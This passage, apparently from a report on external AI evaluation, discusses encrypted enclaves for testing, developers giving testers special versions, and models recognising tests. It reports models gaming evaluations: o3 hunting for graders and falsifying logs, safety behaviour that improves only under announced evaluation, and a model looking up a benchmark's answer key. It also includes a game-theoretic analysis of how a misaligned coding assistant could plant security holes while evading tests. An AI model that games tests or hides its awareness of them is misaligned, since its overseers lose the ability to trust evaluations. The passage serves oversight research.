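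An enclave protects the prompts only while they are inside it. It cannot rule out that someone leaked them earlier or that their writers reused material already online. MLCommons reduced these risks by requiring its data providers to sign confidentiality agreements and by using prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI and the public still have to trust that everyone kept to those agreements.

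A developer may also have trained on similar questions, since MLCommons publishes its hazard categories and provides practice prompts. Like practice on multiple-choice questions, this training could raise the score even though the reserve prompts were held out.

Encryption also does not prevent adaptive reuse if the developer learns its score after every test. The agreed software could limit the number of tests, or keep a public record of each attempt with a hash of the weights. The record would also help customers, who can value a developer's inability to see the test only if they can verify it.

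### Larger models and agents

The pilot needed only one GPU. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 GPUs like the pilot's. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the system to large groups of connected GPUs. Blackwell's encrypted links should make this easier, but Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information even if the messages were encrypted.

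Agents pose a different problem because many need to send data outside the enclave. If a test asks an agent to research a dangerous chemical, its web searches will reveal the subject to the search company. If the developer runs the search tool, the developer will see the queries too. The evaluator could put copies of websites and other tools inside the enclave, but both parties would then have more code to check, and the agent might behave differently with imitation tools.

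Evaluating agents is already difficult without encryption. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the results.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with dangerous agents. They suggest that if a model changed its own weights or the software controlling it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. This would require repeated checks during the test, because a hash calculated when the software loads does not change if the model later alters a program in memory.

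Enclaves could also allow tests that an ordinary API does not. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor can record a model's internal activations and alter them to see how its behaviour changes. The weights stay in the enclave, which controls what data the auditor can take out. An outside evaluator could use this design to run probes that the developer has never seen.

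### What a score from an enclave means

The enclave can help protect a test, but it does not make the test any better. MLCommons itself warns that a good AILuminate score does not mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark has not found critical weaknesses. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts may not resemble what real users ask. MLCommons also says results vary considerably depending on which prompts are chosen and because the software that judges the answers makes errors. In the pilot, AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves, which avoided the software's errors but not the other problems.

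Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about a model outside the settings tested. To check whether they are, an evaluator would have to compare scores with how models behave in use, which doesn't require an enclave.

Double-blind testing can also make mistakes harder to find. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, so it could not point out a badly written prompt or a response that AVERI had misjudged. Google's trainers could not learn from the failures either.

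## Hiding who is testing and that a test is under way

In the double-blind pilot, Google could not read AVERI's prompts, but it knew that AVERI was testing its model. A developer that recognises a tester could give that tester a safer model than customers get. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. An evaluator can hide from the developer by opening an ordinary customer account, but the model receives only the prompts and could still recognise a familiar test.

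### Special versions for testers

The usual precedent is Volkswagen's emissions software, described earlier. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists other cases. Some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but HP issued a software update programmed to make the printers reject those cartridges several months later. An anonymous tester who bought a printer and tested it once would have missed this, so testers also need to repeat their tests.

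In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high rating from Chatbot Arena. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released for download ranked much lower when the Arena tested it. Meta's announcement had called the entry experimental, and the company said it tries out many custom versions. Testing the downloadable weights would have helped the Arena here, but anonymity would not have, because Meta chose which version to enter.

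When a developer keeps the weights private, an evaluator can send the same prompts from a named account and an anonymous one to check whether both reach the same model. This works poorly for rare behaviour. Suppose customers get a version that answers one in 200 dangerous requests, while the tester's version answers none. The anonymous account would have to send about 600 requests to have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Even three such answers, the average for 600 requests, would be weak evidence that the models differ, because if both accounts reached the same model, three dangerous answers would all go to the anonymous account one time in eight.

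A difference may also have an innocent cause, such as a developer trying an update on some customers. The evaluator would have to ask the developer about this, which would reveal the test.

### What an anonymous tester gives up

A tester with an ordinary account cannot use the model until it is released, and so cannot warn anyone beforehand, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The commercial version's safeguards can also hide what the model is able to do, and request limits may leave the tester with too small a sample.

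METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how much a developer can share with an evaluator it knows. OpenAI gave METR an early version of the model and access to its reasoning. It also answered questions about the model's training, and said it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Eight days into the evaluation, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results, and METR reran its tests. An anonymous tester would not have received this warning and might have published faulty results.

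For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version, alongside the final one.

In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve both of METR's reports. METR says the review of the 2025 report did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, though METR could freely publish results that needed only public access. METR had no independent check on OpenAI's answers and assumed they were true.

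An anonymous tester may also lose its account before the test is finished, because a monitoring system may mistake its prompts for a criminal's and block the account. A named tester can ask for an exemption, but the developer then knows which account to treat differently.

Secret testing could also damage trust. OpenAI answered METR's questions voluntarily, and a developer that discovered an evaluator's hidden accounts might answer fewer questions next time. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the evaluator will run some tests from ordinary accounts after release, without saying when or from which accounts. The developer could promise to restore any account it had blocked once the evaluator came forward. The evaluator could then do its most detailed work under its own name before release, and use the anonymous tests to check that customers get the same model.

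### How models recognise tests

Hiding the evaluator's name from the model may achieve little, because a model can recognise a test without knowing who runs it. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of a partly trained version of its o3 model. In five tests of alignment, the model's reasoning mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is a known source of such tests, but the model seemed to use the word for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. OpenAI also quotes METR's observation that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation.

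METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was working on a METR task. Apollo Research (2025), which tests models for scheming, showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet a transcript of one of its tests and asked what the conversation was for. The model almost always correctly answered that it was an alignment test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in 12 models. Each model read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, which measures how well these scores separated tests from real use, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among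 the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did better than its older ones.

These models read whole transcripts and answered direct questions about them, so they might recognise fewer tests while working on a task. They could also have concealed what they knew, but Li and colleagues did not test for this. The writing style of the replies affected the results too. The models were more likely to judge a real transcript as real if a Claude model had written the replies than if a GPT or Gemini model had.

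Evaluators also count how often models mention a test unprompted, but this can understate how often they recognize one. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AI Security Institute figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions in its documentation that a lower rate could mean the model is hiding its awareness, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests,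 so they can't be used to rank the models.

Training can remove this kind of evidence. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 had a reason to falsify a log. Late in one stage of training, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and in 54.9% its reasoning discussed how someone might monitor or score it. In the released model, these rates were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about monitoring.

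A tester who hides from the developer may be unable to tell whether the model has recognised the test. Apollo Research describes reading a model's chain of thought as a primary way to detect evaluation awareness, but evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access.

Models may also try to find out how a test works while they take it. OpenAI found that as o3's training went on, the model reasoned more often about what would earn a reward and sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

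### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent models 313 forbidden requests, using a role-play jailbreak to make refusal less likely. They then repeated the test with a notice explaining that the model was being formally evaluated, what the evaluation covered and what its consequences might be. The share of safe responses rose from 55% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 3% to 78% for a large Mistral model, but only from 5% to 10% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The notice also revealed the subject of the evaluation, so the models may have responded partly to that.

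Another part of the experiment suggests that telling a model it is not in a test may not restore its usual behaviour. The Mistral model gave safe responses 6% of the time when it had only general background about safety evaluations and a prompt to consider whether it was in one. When it could also see records of its five most recent test items, the rate rose to 92%, and its reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 97% of cases. When Fan and colleagues then added a false statement that no evaluation was taking place, mentions of an evaluation fell to 6%, but 72% of responses were still safe. The model may have recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning, or the records of its earlier answers may have led it to answer similarly.

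Other evidence suggests the effect is smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and others that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was reasonable if the evaluator could not tell how much the recognition mattered. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could investigate further. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations during a test to make it behave as it did with real users.

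### The test-or-deployment game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to show what an evaluator gains if a model cannot distinguish tests from real use. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and releases it only if none of the code has a security hole. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and has the goal of planting security holes in customers' code.

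If a misaligned assistant planted holes at random in 1% of tasks, the tests would almost certainly expose it, and an assistant that passed would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned. But a strategic assistant that recognised every test would plant no holes during testing and 10,000 afterwards, so the company would learn nothing about its intentions from the pass.

Now suppose that the assistant cannot distinguish tests from real work and remembers nothing between tasks. It has to choose one probability, p, of planting a hole in any task. It passes all the tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ and, if released, plants 10,000p holes on average. If it gains nothing from honest work, it will choose p to maximise

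(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · 10,000p

The misaligned assistant's best choice is to plant a hole with probability p = 1/1,001, or in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and plants about ten holes if it does. The tests therefore catch most misaligned assistants and greatly limit the harm from the rest. But a pass lowers the chance that an assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%. Running 10,000 tests would leave that figure unchanged, because a misaligned assistant would plant holes a tenth as often, but one that passed would plant only about one hole.

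An assistant that gains a little from honest work has more to lose by getting caught. If it values each honest task at more than about a thousandth of the value of a planted hole, its best policy is never to plant one.

These results change if real work sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, such as a document signed with a real bank's secret key. Suppose one real task in 100 has such a sign and no test does. A misaligned assistant's best strategy is then to behave perfectly until it sees one. It passes however many tests the company runs, then plants about 100 holes. To prevent this, the company would have to imitate such signs in its tests or keep them out of the assistant's real work.

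In practice, models get less reliable clues. The next table applies Li and colleagues' AUROC figures to the same example, using the bell-curve assumption from the earlier discussion of detectors. The assistant plants a hole only when a task looks so much like real work that just one test in 2,000 would look as real.

| AUROC for telling tests from real use | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average number of holes planted after passing |
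|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 61% | 5 |
| 0.76 | 61% | 110 |
| 0.89 | 61% | 600 |

An assistant with even a modest ability to recognise real work could therefore do a lot of damage. The exact numbers are speculative because they depend on the most convincing 1 in 2,000 tests, and Li and colleagues had only 413 tests. The calculation also assumes that the company notices every hole during testing. An assistant that could disguise holes as honest mistakes would have less need to recognise tests.

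### The conflict with open science

Researchers publish tests so that others can check and reuse them, but publication also makes tests easier to recognise. Kovařík and colleagues note that useful benchmarks tend to leave a larger "information footprint" in public data. A developer that uses canary strings to filter out the test files may still train its model on articles that discuss the test.

Models with internet access can also look up a test while taking it. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and found the answer key. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers. Blocking access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

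Research on evaluation awareness could make the problem worse. Li and colleagues published their questions and transcripts so that evaluators can find out which tests are easy to recognise, but a model trained on that material might get better at recognising them. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a test's design while hiding its questions. This does not fully solve the problem, because a description of the scenario may be all a model needs to recognise the test. Evaluators could withhold the details that identify a test until they retire it, but this would also delay outside criticism.

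None of the studies described here compares named and anonymous evaluators while holding everything else equal. Fan and colleagues varied whether the model knew about the test, not who was running it. An evaluator could partly test the effect of identity by giving a model the same tasks twice, once with METR's name in the files and once with the name of an invented software company. Given how loosely o3 used the word "Redwood", changing the name alone would probably make little difference. To learn whether developers treat known testers differently, the evaluator would need to run the same tasks through named and anonymous accounts at the same time.
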